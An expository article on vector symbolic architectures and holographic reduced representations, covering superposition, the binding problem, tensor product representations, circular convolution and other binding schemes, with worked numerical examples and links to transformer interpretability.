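# Vector symbolic architectures and holographic representations as engineered superposition

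## Storing many items in one vector, and the binding problem

A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) represents symbols, and structures made of symbols, as long lists of numbers, or vectors. Each symbol has its own vector, called a hypervector, with several hundred to many thousand components. Addition puts several items into one vector, and a binding operation combines two vectors into one that represents the pair. Many schemes also use a permutation, a fixed reshuffling of the components, to mark order. The resulting structure, such as a whole sentence, is also a single vector. The field is also called "hyperdimensional computing", the name Kanerva (2009) gave it in *Hyperdimensional Computing*. "Holographic" means that every component holds some information about every item, so damaging a tenth of the components slightly degrades all the items instead of erasing any particular one.

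Engineers have built VSA systems for robotics, language processing and the classification of biomedical signals. Other researchers came to the subject through language models, which also hold words in vectors with thousands of components and keep track of who did what to whom, though nobody designed a scheme for this. Whether the models do it the way a VSA does is an empirical question that neither the algebra nor the success of a purpose-built system can settle.

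### Why random vectors barely overlap

Suppose two vectors x and y have N components each, and a fair coin flip sets every component to +1 or −1. The usual measure of their similarity is the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. Both lengths are √N, so the cosine is (1/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ. Each product xᵢyᵢ is also +1 or −1 with equal chance, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of N independent products has mean 0 and variance N, so its standard deviation is √N. Dividing by N gives the cosine a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√N.

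For N = 100 that is 0.1, and for N = 10,000 it is 0.01. A vector's cosine with itself is 1, so two unrelated symbols in 10,000 dimensions are easy to tell apart because they are nearly orthogonal. Kanerva works with strings of 10,000 bits, where two random strings differ in 5,000 places, give or take 50. Chance similarity is a bigger problem at N = 100, where a vocabulary of a thousand symbols has about half a million pairs and well over a thousand of them have a cosine of at least 0.3 in absolute value.

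At most N vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in N dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with N (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance that a given pair of random hypervectors has a cosine larger than ε in size is at most 2·exp(−Nε²/2). With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that chance is so small that someone could draw ten billion hypervectors and still be 98 percent sure that every pair lies within six degrees of a right angle. A designer who needs a new symbol can therefore draw another random vector without changing or lengthening the existing ones. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware* (Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, 2021)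 suggests more than 1,000 dimensions as a rule of thumb.

### Adding vectors and reading the sum

Superposition, or bundling, means adding several vectors so that the sum stays similar to each of them. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, describes the sum of two vectors as "similar to each and not very similar to anything else". For example, with N = 8, the sum of the first three vectors below is (1, 1, −3, 1, 1, −1, 3, −1).

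| Word | Hypervector (signs of the eight components) | Dot product with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| cats | + + − + − − + − | 10 |
| chase | + − − − + − + + | 6 |
| dogs | − + − + + + + − | 8 |
| birds (not in the sum) | + + + − + − − − | −2 |

If the four vectors were exactly perpendicular, the three members would each score 8 and "birds" would score 0. The differences from these values are crosstalk, the noise that the other items in a sum add when one item is read out. "Cats" scores 10 because its vector happens to have a dot product of 2 with the vector for "dogs". "Chase" scores 6 because its dot products with the other two members add up to -2.

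With only eight components, the scores depend heavily on chance. In 10,000 dimensions, after division by N, each of the three members scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.014, and an absent word scores 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.017. Members and absent words are then easy to tell apart. But each further item adds crosstalk, which limits how many items a vector of a given length can hold.

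To recover the members of a sum, one needs the codebook, the stored list of known symbol vectors. One compares the sum with every entry and keeps those that score high. Plate distinguishes this recognition from reconstruction. A sum stores its members well enough to tell them apart from other candidates, but far too poorly to rebuild them from the sum alone. Because the members only have to be recognized, the sum needs to carry little information. Picking three words out of a codebook of 1,024 takes at most 30 bits, which a vector of 10,000 components can easily hold.

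The codebook also repairs damaged vectors. If 3,000 of the 10,000 signs in the vector for "cats" flip, the damaged version still has a cosine of 0.4 with the original, while its cosine with any other entry stays within a few hundredths of zero. Clean-up replaces the noisy vector with its nearest codebook entry, which restores "cats" exactly. In his simulations, Plate kept the stored vectors in an array and computed a dot product with each one. He also wanted the memory to indicate when no stored vector was close enough. What counts as noise depends on what is in the codebook. Kleyko and colleagues note that if a crosstalk term were itself a stored entry, the system would not treat it as noise.

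### The binding problem

If a sentence is encoded as the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, because addition ignores order. In the example above, both are (1, 1, −3, 1, 1, −1, 3, −1). *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of sentences and adds pairs from outside language, such as 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. The classic example from vision is a scene with a red square and a blue circle. Its plain sum, red + square + blue + circle, is the same as that of a scene with a blue square and a red circle.

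The two vectors are identical, so no decoder can tell them apart. The information about which item goes with which was lost when the items were added. More dimensions do not help, because they reduce crosstalk between vectors that are slightly too similar but cannot separate identical ones. Cognitive scientists call the general difficulty the binding problem, and the loss itself is called the "superposition catastrophe".

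An obvious fix is to give a separate random vector to each pairing of a role (a position in a structure, such as subject) with a filler (the content that occupies it). Cats-as-subject gets one vector and cats-as-object another, so the two sentences now have different sums. The number of vectors is manageable, at least for simple roles. Twenty thousand words in ten roles make 200,000 pairs, and a space of 10,000 dimensions has room for far more than that.

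However, the vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are now as unrelated as those for "cats" and "Tuesday". A system can't apply what it has learned about cats as subjects to cats as objects, and it has no vector for a new pair. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way, because a model would have to learn a separate representation for every combination of word and position.

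Simple roles also fail to distinguish some beliefs that contain two relations. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) gives the example of the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. Its features would be John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. But the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same features, since "Mary-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. Narrower features, such as one for John as the agent of loving Mary, would separate the two beliefs, but the number of primitive features would then climb towards the number of sentences in the language.

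A workable scheme therefore needs a rule that computes a pair's vector from the vectors for its role and filler, so a new pair of familiar parts gets its vector immediately. It also needs an operation, called unbinding, that recovers one member of the pair given the other, exactly or approximately.

### Where the field came from

Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticising not just one encoding but all of connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units. Their main argument starts from what they call systematicity. Any native English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book might understand only one of them, because each phrase would be a separate item. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.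 They argued that connectionist representations have no parts in this sense. They granted that a network could implement a symbol system, but said the explanation would then lie in the symbols, and the network would only be their implementation.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky made the first of the replies that led to today's VSAs. In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, Smolensky (1987) described the tensor product representation (TPR), which binds a role to a filler by multiplying every component of one vector with every component of the other. Smolensky (1990) gave the full account in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* and said that the work had begun as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose critique had presumably circulated before it was printed. The method answers the charge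 that network states cannot have constituents, but the product of two vectors with N components has N² components, and every further level of nesting multiplies the size again.

Tony Plate avoided this growth in size in the early 1990s with the holographic reduced representation (HRR). It binds two vectors by circular convolution, which compresses their N² products into N numbers. A bound pair therefore has the same length as its parts and can serve as a part in something larger. Pentti Kanerva developed a version for strings of bits in the mid-1990s, and Ross Gayler developed one that multiplies vectors component by component. Ernst Kussul and Dmitri Rachkovskij, among others, had reached similar ideas at around the same time.

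The family got its name from Gayler's 2003 paper, *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had complained that binding in language is vastly harder than the red-square examples suggest. By Gayler's informal count, Jackendoff's analysis of "The little star's beside a big star" contains about 130 tokens and 160 relations between them. The sentence also mentions two stars, which a plain sum cannot keep apart because star + star is 2 × star. Gayler argued that VSAs have the operations to handle these problems, but acknowledged that while wiring up a fixed template was trivially easy, no existing system could compose whatever structure the input called for.

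### Transformers, and ways of looking inside them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. Every layer then adds its output to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers can cancel earlier content by adding its negative, but they never overwrite it.

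Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn the stream xᵢ of each token i into three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ scores how well token j matches the query of token i. The model divides the scores by the square root of the number of components in a key, then converts them into positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Another matrix maps the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ back to the width of the stream, and the layer adds the result to xᵢ. In a typical language model, j runs over token i and the tokens before it. Each layer contains many such attention heads side by side. Position signals provide word order. Some models add them to the token vectors, and others build them into the queries and keys.

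The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every component, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix turns the last token's stream into a score for every possible next token.

The most common working assumption about what the vectors in the stream encode is the linear representation hypothesis. As McCoy and colleagues frame it, every concept has a vector, and the model's internal vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Some versions weight the terms. The simplest form, with one concept per word, has the binding problem, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. Transformers do distinguish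 the two sentences. This may be because the concepts include roles, because the model performs binding, or because the information stays spread over the separate streams of the three tokens and never has to fit into one vector.

The sum in this hypothesis resembles the sum in a VSA, but in a VSA a designer chooses the symbol vectors and the rules for combining them, and keeps the codebook. In learned superposition, a network learns during training to represent more features than it has dimensions, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the features are and which directions represent them.

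A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors. To test for grammatical number, they collect the vectors for many sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b predicts the label for a vector h. If the probe also succeeds on sentences it was not fitted to, a linear rule can read the property from the vectors, though the model itself may not use it.

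A causal intervention tests whether a network uses a representation. Researchers change an internal vector during a run and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In a well-known example, strengthening a component for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model bring up the bridge constantly, but this is evidence about a single concept, not about binding. McCoy and colleagues tested binding with the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They edited the network's vector to move "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective, and the network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This edit changes only a word's role, so it would be impossible in a plain sum of word vectors, which doesn't encode roles.

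## Binding with the tensor product

Smolensky's tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th component of f times the b-th component of r. The two vectors can differ in length. A filler with 300 components and a role with 25 give a table of 7,500 numbers. A whole structure with M pairs is the sum of its tables:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + f_M ⊗ r_M

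This sum is the tensor product representation (TPR), and it is no larger than the representation of a single pair. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the example of the digit sequence 2, 1, 7, where the fillers are the digits and the roles are "first", "second" and "third".

If the three role vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the columns of T are the vectors for 2, 1 and 7, in that order, and each column is a separate slot for one filler. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier connectionist encodings of structure were special cases of the tensor product, many of them with separate slots like these. For example, NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had a separate block of units for each of seven letter positions. With other role vectors, each filler spreads over several columns and shares them with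 the other fillers. Roles can then resemble one another, so neighbouring positions, for instance, can have similar vectors.

### Exact unbinding

A small example uses vectors with two components and leaves out the verb. Let the role vectors be r₁ = (1, 0) for "subject" and r₂ = (1, 1) for "object", which are not perpendicular. Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, −1).

| | First row of the table | Second row |
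|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Sum for "cats chase dogs" | 4, 3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum for "dogs chase cats" | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

The two sentences now have different sums. The dot product of each row of the first sentence's sum with the unbinding vector u₁ = (1, −1) gives its subject: (4 − 3, 1 + 1) = (1, 2), which is "cats". Doing the same with the object's unbinding vector, u₂ = (0, 1), gives (3, −1), which is "dogs". Both answers are exact, so no clean-up step is needed.

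This works because multiplying a single table f ⊗ r by a vector u gives f times the number r·u. Suppose that r_i·u_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Then

T u_j = Σᵢ fᵢ (rᵢ·u_j) = f_j

and every other filler drops out. Such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. To construct u_j, subtract from r_j its projection onto the space that the other roles span, and call the remainder p. The remainder can't be zero, since r_j would then be a weighted sum of the other roles. It is perpendicular to all of them, and its dot product with r_j is p·p, because the part subtracted from r_j is perpendicular to p. So u_j = p/(p·p) has the required properties. In the example, the projection of r₁ onto r₂ is (½, ½), which leaves p = (½, −½) with p·p = ½, and dividing gives (1, −1).

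The proof holds for any fillers, even similar ones, and decoding doesn't require a list of them. Decoding does require the full set of roles, because each unbinding vector depends on all of them, so adding a role generally changes the unbinding vectors of the others. When roles are very similar, unbinding can greatly amplify small errors in T. For two roles of length 1 at an angle θ, the unbinding vectors have length 1/sin θ. At one degree this length is about 57, so an error in T can become about 57 times larger in the recovered filler.

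### Unbinding with the roles themselves

A decoder can skip the calculation of unbinding vectors and multiply T by the role vector instead. Smolensky calls this self-addressing unbinding. If the roles are perpendicular, it returns the right filler up to a scale factor. Otherwise other fillers intrude, and filler j enters the answer for role i with a weight, relative to the correct filler, of

(r_j·r_i) / (r_i·r_i)

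In the example, unbinding with r₁ gives (4, 1), which is cats + dogs, so the unwanted dogs term has the same weight as cats. Unbinding with r₂ gives (7, 0), which is cats + 2 × dogs. The cosine of (4, 1) is 0.84 with "dogs" and 0.65 with "cats", so clean-up would return "dogs" as both subject and object.

The same operation can also be described as a simple learning network. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows by the product of the activities at its two ends. Connections from role units to filler units would therefore grow into the table T, and presenting a role to this network is the same as self-addressing unbinding. If the role vectors are linearly independent, Widrow–Hoff learning builds connections that retrieve each role's filler exactly, but it has to go through the pairs repeatedly.

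Self-addressing unbinding matters most when there are more roles than role dimensions, because the roles can't then be linearly independent and exact unbinding vectors don't exist for all of them. Suppose the example gains a third role, r₃ = (0, 1), which equals r₂ − r₁. A third filler f₃ then adds f₃ ⊗ r₂ − f₃ ⊗ r₁ to the table. The result is identical to the table for a two-role structure with fillers f₁ − f₃ and f₂ + f₃. Linear algebra can't distinguish the two structures, but a decoder with a codebook may be able to if f₁ − f₃ is not in the codebook.

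A tensor product with overlapping roles accepts any number of fillers but gradually gets noisier as more are added, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation. A row of n slots, by contrast, holds n fillers perfectly and has no room for another. For random roles of length 1 with N components, he calculated the average size of one intrusion as √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.08 for N = 100. At that size, the intrusions from about 13 pairs would add up to the size of the correct filler. He considered this estimate very conservative because it adds the absolute sizes of the intrusions, which in practice have both signs and largely cancel.

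### Shared roles and repeated fillers

Unbinding still works when one filler has two roles. "Dogs chase dogs" gives dogs ⊗ (subject + object), and unbinding either role returns "dogs". A decoder can also unbind the filler "dogs" to find its roles. This returns the sum subject + object, and the decoder can identify both roles by comparing the sum with a codebook of roles.

Two fillers in one role are a bigger problem. Storing "cats chase dogs" and "birds chase worms" in the same table gives a subject of cats + birds and an object of dogs + worms, but so does storing "cats chase worms" and "birds chase dogs". The binding problem recurs at the level of sentences, since the table records each word's role but not which subject goes with which object.

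More specific roles can help. Smolensky describes an earlier model whose roles amount to "agent of loving" or "patient of hating", each the tensor product of a verb and a general role. This separates Fodor and Pylyshyn's two beliefs, because Mary as the patient of loving and Mary as the patient of hating have different tables. Multiplication supplies the combinations, so contrary to their objection, each one doesn't require a new primitive feature. The model still can't separate two sentences with the same verb. Roles defined by neighbours, such as "immediately before b", distinguish the letter pairs ab and cd from ad and cb, but they give the strings aaa and aaaa the same set of role–filler pairs.

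A related limit affects any linear operation on these representations. Changing one filler always changes T by the same amount, whatever the other fillers are. Zhang and McCoy use this to explain vector analogies: the vector for 2, 1, 7, minus that for 3, 1, 0, plus that for 3, 5, 0, is exactly the vector for 2, 5, 7. It also means that the vectors for the strings ax, bx, ay and by satisfy ax − bx − ay + by = 0, whatever vectors the designer chooses for the symbols and positions. The outputs of a linear readout must satisfy the same equation, so it can't output 1 for ax and by and 0 for the other two, since 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 is not 0. Producing those outputs takes a nonlinear step, even though the four strings are distinct.

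### Trees and the growth in size

The remedy for two sentences with the same verb is to treat each whole sentence as a filler and bind it to a role of its own, such as "first clause". The same recursion encodes trees. With the roles "left" and "right", the phrase "chase dogs" is chase ⊗ left + dogs ⊗ right. Putting this phrase on the right of a larger tree, with "cats" on the left, gives

cats ⊗ left + chase ⊗ left ⊗ right + dogs ⊗ right ⊗ right

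Unbinding the outermost "right" returns the whole representation of "chase dogs", which the system can use without taking it apart. Smolensky also proved that when the role vectors for all positions in a tree are linearly independent, extracting a branch and joining two trees are both linear operations. One matrix multiplication can thus act on all the words of a tree at once.

The drawback of the tensor product is that its tables grow with each level of nesting. If every vector has 10 components, a word takes 10 numbers, a word in a role takes 100, and a word in a role inside another role takes 1,000. Six levels of nesting take 10 million. Words at different depths have tables of different sizes, which can't be added directly, so the tree above needs one table of 100 numbers and another of 1,000. Shorter role vectors only slow the growth. Two roles need only two dimensions, so the sizes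 become 10, 20 and 40, doubling at each level and passing 10 million after 20 levels. Kleyko and colleagues note that whether the TPR counts as a VSA depends on whether one requires vectors to keep a fixed size, and suggest thinking of it as a predecessor.

Smolensky acknowledged the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units and offered two partial solutions. Graceful saturation lets a designer use fewer role dimensions than roles and accept some noise. A designer can also discard units, as some existing models did. In a model of letter triples by David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton, three groups of N units would give N³ products, but the model kept only N of them. Smolensky left the consequences of discarding units for later work.

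### Paying only for the positions in use

Thirty years later, Smolensky returned to the first answer with Coleman Haley in *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme* (Haley and Smolensky, 2020). They proposed that the necessary size depends on how many positions a structure fills, not on how many it could fill. They gave roles random vectors, unbound with those same vectors, and cleaned up the results.

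For random structures with fillers of 100 components, the error rate was generally below 1 percent when there were fewer than two pairs per role dimension. Raising the number of possible fillers from 2,000 to 50,000 made little difference. The ratio was about the same for news sentences, with 25 role dimensions for up to about 50 words, even though the vocabulary had about three million entries and related words had similar vectors. This is far better than Smolensky's early estimate, partly because intrusions cancel and clean-up tolerates a large error if it doesn't point towards a wrong entry. The ratio of two also depends on filler length, since longer random fillers make such errors less harmful.

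Repeating a filler removes much of this protection. In Haley and Smolensky's worst case, one role holds filler a and M others all hold filler b, so every intrusion is a multiple of b. For large M, the probability of reading b instead of a is at most e^(−N/2M)/√(2πN/M). Keeping this bound below 1 percent requires about six role dimensions per pair, although the measured errors were well below the bound.

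Trees have too many possible positions to store a random vector for each. Haley and Smolensky write the path from a node to the root as a string of bits and feed it to a cryptographic hash function, which turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. The output determines the role vector, so the system can recompute the same vector for a position whenever it is needed. Labels also indicate whether a node has children and whether it is the last child of its parent, which the decoder uses to determine where to look next.

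They tested this on 35,379 parse trees of English sentences. With 200 role components and 150 filler components, or 30,000 numbers in all, the error stayed below 1 percent for trees of fewer than 150 nodes. Exact unbinding would take 8.6 × 10⁵⁷ numbers if every possible position had its own dimension. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the test trees have fewer than 6.5 million nodes in total, so nearly all possible positions never occur. But even with dimensions only for the positions that do occur, exact unbinding could require hundreds of millions of numbers.

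Trees held only 0.69 to 1 pairs per role dimension, partly because one misread label can make the decoder skip a branch or search an empty one. Hashing also loses an attractive feature of the original scheme, the systematic relation between the vectors of related positions. Without that relation, no single 200-by-200 matrix can extract the left branch of every tree.

### The linearly transformed version

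Researchers who look for TPRs inside trained models use a looser form:

h = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Here h is the model's internal vector. The entries of the summed table form a single column, the matrix W maps this column to a vector of the same length as h, and b is a constant vector. McCoy and colleagues call this a linearly-transformed TPR, though with b included the transformation is affine.

W is needed partly because a table of 7,500 numbers can't equal a hidden vector of 4,096, and partly because there is no reason to expect a network to use the coordinates a designer would choose. Suppose the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a pair of letters is a list of two numbers, so that CA is (3, 1). A network might instead store the sum of the two numbers plus 5, followed by their difference. CA is then (9, 2) and AC is (9, −2). Neither looks like a pair of letters, but the next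 layer can recover the original by subtracting 5 from the first number and multiplying by a matrix, which are operations network layers perform anyway. If W has an inverse, subtracting b, applying the inverse and unbinding gives exactly the same fillers as before.

When W shortens the column, W has no inverse, and whether the fillers can still be recovered depends on what W discards. The formula then also covers encodings that designers regard as rivals to the TPR. Plate's scheme fits the formula because circular convolution is a linear compression of the tensor product. A plain sum of word vectors also fits, if every role has the same vector. With long enough filler and role vectors, W can assign an unrelated vector to each pair, which is the scheme with separate codes for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. A close fit to a model's hidden vectors therefore doesn't by itself show that the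 model composes fillers with roles. Fitting the formula on some pairs and testing it on others is more informative, because separate codes wouldn't predict the vector of a new pair.

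## Binding that keeps the vector the same size

Circular convolution, which Plate's HRR uses for binding, reduces the N² entries of the tensor product to N by sorting them into N groups and adding up each group. Other researchers found other ways to do this reduction, and the method determines whether unbinding is exact and whether the order of the parts matters.

### Circular convolution

HRR vectors consist of real numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/N, which gives each vector a length of about 1. With components numbered from 0 to N − 1, the binding z = a ∘ b is

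z_k = Σ_j a_j b_{k−j}

where the index k − j wraps around, so that −1 means N − 1. In the table for a = (1, 2, −1) and b = (3, −1, 2), each arrow shows which component of z receives the product.

| | b₀ = 3 | b₁ = −1 | b₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ = 1 | 3 → z₀ | −1 → z₁ | 2 → z₂ |
| a₁ = 2 | 6 → z₁ | −2 → z₂ | 4 → z₀ |
| a₂ = −1 | −3 → z₂ | 1 → z₀ | −2 → z₁ |

The products for each component lie on a diagonal that runs down to the left and re-enters at the right edge. Summing each of the three diagonals gives z = (8, 3, −3).

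To recover b from z and a, HRR uses circular correlation, Σ_j a_j z_{j+k}. Substituting the formula for z shows that b_k appears in this sum multiplied by Σ a_j², which is close to 1. The remaining terms are products of unrelated components and act as noise. HRR needs clean-up even when z holds a single pair, because the result contains about as much noise as signal, and for large N its cosine with b is only about 0.71.

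### From convolution to phases

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a list of N frequency components, which are generally complex numbers:

A_k = Σ_j a_j ω^{jk}, with ω = e^(−2πi/N)

Circular convolution puts the product a_j b_m into component j + m of z. The transform of z is therefore

Z_k = Σ_j Σ_m a_j b_m ω^{(j+m)k} = A_k B_k

The wrap-around doesn't change the powers of ω, because ω^N = 1. The Fourier transform of the convolution is therefore the component-by-component product of the two vectors' transforms. With the fast Fourier transform, computing the convolution takes on the order of N log N steps instead of N².

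The transform also shows where the noise in unbinding comes from. Correlation multiplies Z_k by the complex conjugate of A_k, which gives |A_k|² B_k. This would equal B_k if every |A_k| were 1, but in a random HRR vector |A_k|² is 1 only on average and varies widely. Dividing by A_k would recover B_k exactly from a clean pair, but about one frequency in a hundred has |A_k| below 0.1, and there division amplifies any noise in z at least tenfold. HRR uses the approximate inverse for this reason, as *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) explains, citing Plate's book.

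Plate's other scheme, the Fourier holographic reduced representation (FHRR), removes the problem by starting from N random complex numbers of size 1, each of which can be described by its angle. Binding adds the angles of two vectors and unbinding subtracts them, so unbinding is exact. Superposition adds the complex numbers and usually keeps only the angles of the sums. HRR can also unbind exactly, while still using real numbers, if the frequency components of its vectors all have size 1.

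FHRR binding takes only N steps, but this saving may not matter in practice. *HyperSpace* (Snyder, Capodieci and colleagues, 2026) compared HRR and FHRR for storing values at positions in space. Their total running times were about the same because similarity calculations and clean-up took most of the time. In the usual number formats, HRR needed half as much memory as FHRR.

### Signs, bits, blocks and matrices

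If the only allowed angles are 0 and 180 degrees, the complex numbers become +1 and −1. The most common form of Gayler's multiply-add-permute (MAP) uses these values and binds vectors by multiplying them component by component. With the eight-component vectors used earlier for "cats" (+ + − + − − + −) and "dogs" (− + − + + + + −), the bound pair is − + + + − − + +. Multiplying it by "cats" gives "dogs" exactly, because each sign times itself is +1. Binding and unbinding are therefore the same operation, so the binding is called self-inverse. Gayler's original version allowed components to be any real number between −1 and 1, so multiplying by the same vector twice only approximately restores the other vector.

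Kanerva's binary spatter code (BSC) is the same scheme with 0 in place of +1 and 1 in place of −1. Multiplication then becomes exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Superposition takes a majority vote at each position and breaks ties at random.

Sparse block codes, which Mika Laiho and colleagues proposed in 2015, divide a vector into blocks and put a single 1 in each. Binding adds the positions of the 1s in matching blocks and wraps around at the end of the block, so a block of length 4 acts as an angle with four possible values. For example, binding positions (2, 0, 3) and (3, 1, 1) gives (1, 1, 0), and subtracting the first list from the result returns the second.

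Matrix binding treats the role and the filler differently. Stephen Gallant and Wendy Okaywe represent a role as an N-by-N matrix R and bind it to a filler by multiplying the filler by R. The inverse of R undoes the binding, and if the rows of R are perpendicular and of length 1, the inverse is the transpose. Vector-derived transformation binding (VTB), by Jan Gosmann and Chris Eliasmith, represents the role as a vector instead. It arranges the role's N components into a √N-by-√N matrix and multiplies each stretch of √N components of the filler by that matrix. The transpose of this smaller matrix undoes the binding only approximately.

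| Scheme | Vectors | Binding | Unbinding | Exact for a single pair? | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRR | real numbers | circular convolution | circular correlation | no | no |
| FHRR | N angles | add angles | subtract angles | yes | no |
| MAP | +1 and −1 | multiply components | multiply again | yes | no |
| BSC | 0 and 1 | XOR | XOR again | yes | no |
| Sparse block codes | one 1 per block | add positions, with wrap-around | subtract positions | yes | no |
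| Matrix binding | filler vector, role matrix | R times filler | inverse of R times result | yes, if R has an inverse | yes |
| VTB | real numbers | matrix built from role, times filler | transposed matrix | no | yes |

In all these schemes a bound pair is unlike both of its parts, but similar parts produce similar pairs. Kleyko and colleagues note that for most bindings the similarity of two pairs is the product of the similarities of their parts. So if "subject" and "object" have unrelated vectors, cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are also unrelated, just as they would be if each had its own random code. But with binding, a rule connects them. In MAP, multiplying by subject ∘ object turns cats-as-subject into cats-as-object, and does the same for every other word.

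### Why these bindings compress the tensor product

Circular convolution and component-wise multiplication are linear in each argument: (a + c) ∘ b equals a ∘ b + c ∘ b, doubling a doubles the result, and the same holds for b. Any operation with this property is a linear map applied to the tensor product. To prove it, let e_j be the vector with a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Then a = Σ a_j e_j and b = Σ b_m e_m, and multiplying out gives

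a ∘ b = Σ_j Σ_m a_j b_m (e_j ∘ e_m)

The numbers a_j b_m are the entries of the table a ⊗ b, and the vectors e_j ∘ e_m don't depend on a or b. If W is the matrix whose columns are these N² vectors, then a ∘ b = W(a ⊗ b).

For circular convolution, e_j ∘ e_m is e_{j+m} with wrap-around, so W adds up the table along its wrapped diagonals. For component-wise multiplication, e_j ∘ e_m is e_j if j = m and zero otherwise, so W keeps only the main diagonal of the table. In matrix binding, the entries of the role's matrix take the place of b. Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024) report in *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* that all the popular VSAs they know of have this form.

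Because W is linear, it also applies to whole structures:

Σ fᵢ ∘ rᵢ = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)

A record built with one of these bindings is thus a linearly transformed TPR whose added constant is zero.

XOR and the addition of angles are linear only after one rewrites bits as signs and angles as complex numbers. Taking a majority vote and, in FHRR, discarding sizes are nonlinear steps that come after W. An older scheme, Rachkovskij and Kussul's context-dependent thinning, doesn't fit at all. It merges sparse binary vectors and then deletes each 1 that doesn't coincide with a 1 in a shuffled copy of the merged vector. The result remains similar to its inputs, so a decoder finds them by similarity search, without unbinding.

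The proof also shows a limit of compression. If the role is known, a single pair contains N unknown numbers, which a vector of N numbers can determine. A sum of M pairs contains M × N unknown numbers, so no binding that keeps the vector at N numbers can recover arbitrary fillers exactly from a sum of several pairs. In FHRR, unbinding r₁ from f₁ ∘ r₁ + f₂ ∘ r₂ gives f₁ exactly, plus f₂ ∘ r₂ with the angles of r₁ subtracted, which clean-up has to remove.

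### Reversed pairs and repeated roles

Most bindings in the table are commutative, meaning that a ∘ b = b ∘ a. This is harmless for a role and a filler, but it means that cats ∘ dogs can't represent an ordered pair. It also causes trouble when structures are nested. The tree for "cats chase dogs" becomes

cats ∘ left + chase ∘ left ∘ right + dogs ∘ right ∘ right

where "chase" is the left child of the right branch. A right child of the left branch would have the same role, right ∘ left. Yeung, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations*, demonstrated the problem with a nested dictionary:

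k₁ ∘ (k₁ ∘ v₁ + k₂ ∘ v₂) + k₂ ∘ (k₁ ∘ v₃ + k₂ ∘ v₄)

Both v₂ and v₃ are bound to k₁ ∘ k₂. With the dictionary encoded in FHRR, a query for either value returned an answer that contained both.

In MAP and BSC, self-inverse binding also makes right ∘ right cancel out, so the last term of the tree is just "dogs", with no role. At three levels of "right", two roles cancel and the word appears to be one level deep. FHRR avoids this because binding a role to itself doubles its angles, which gives a new vector.

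Permutation solves both problems. Suppose a permutation ρ moves every component one place to the right and the last one to the front. For the eight-component vectors, ρ(cats) ∘ dogs is + + − − + − − −, while ρ(dogs) ∘ cats is − − − − − − + −. The two differ in four places out of eight, as two random vectors do on average. For the tree, one permutes everything that goes into a role before binding it:

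left ∘ ρ(cats) + right ∘ ρ(left ∘ ρ(chase) + right ∘ ρ(dogs))

The role of "dogs" is now right ∘ ρ(right), which doesn't cancel. The role of "chase" is right ∘ ρ(left), which differs from left ∘ ρ(right). To read out "dogs", one unbinds "right" and reverses the permutation, then repeats both steps.

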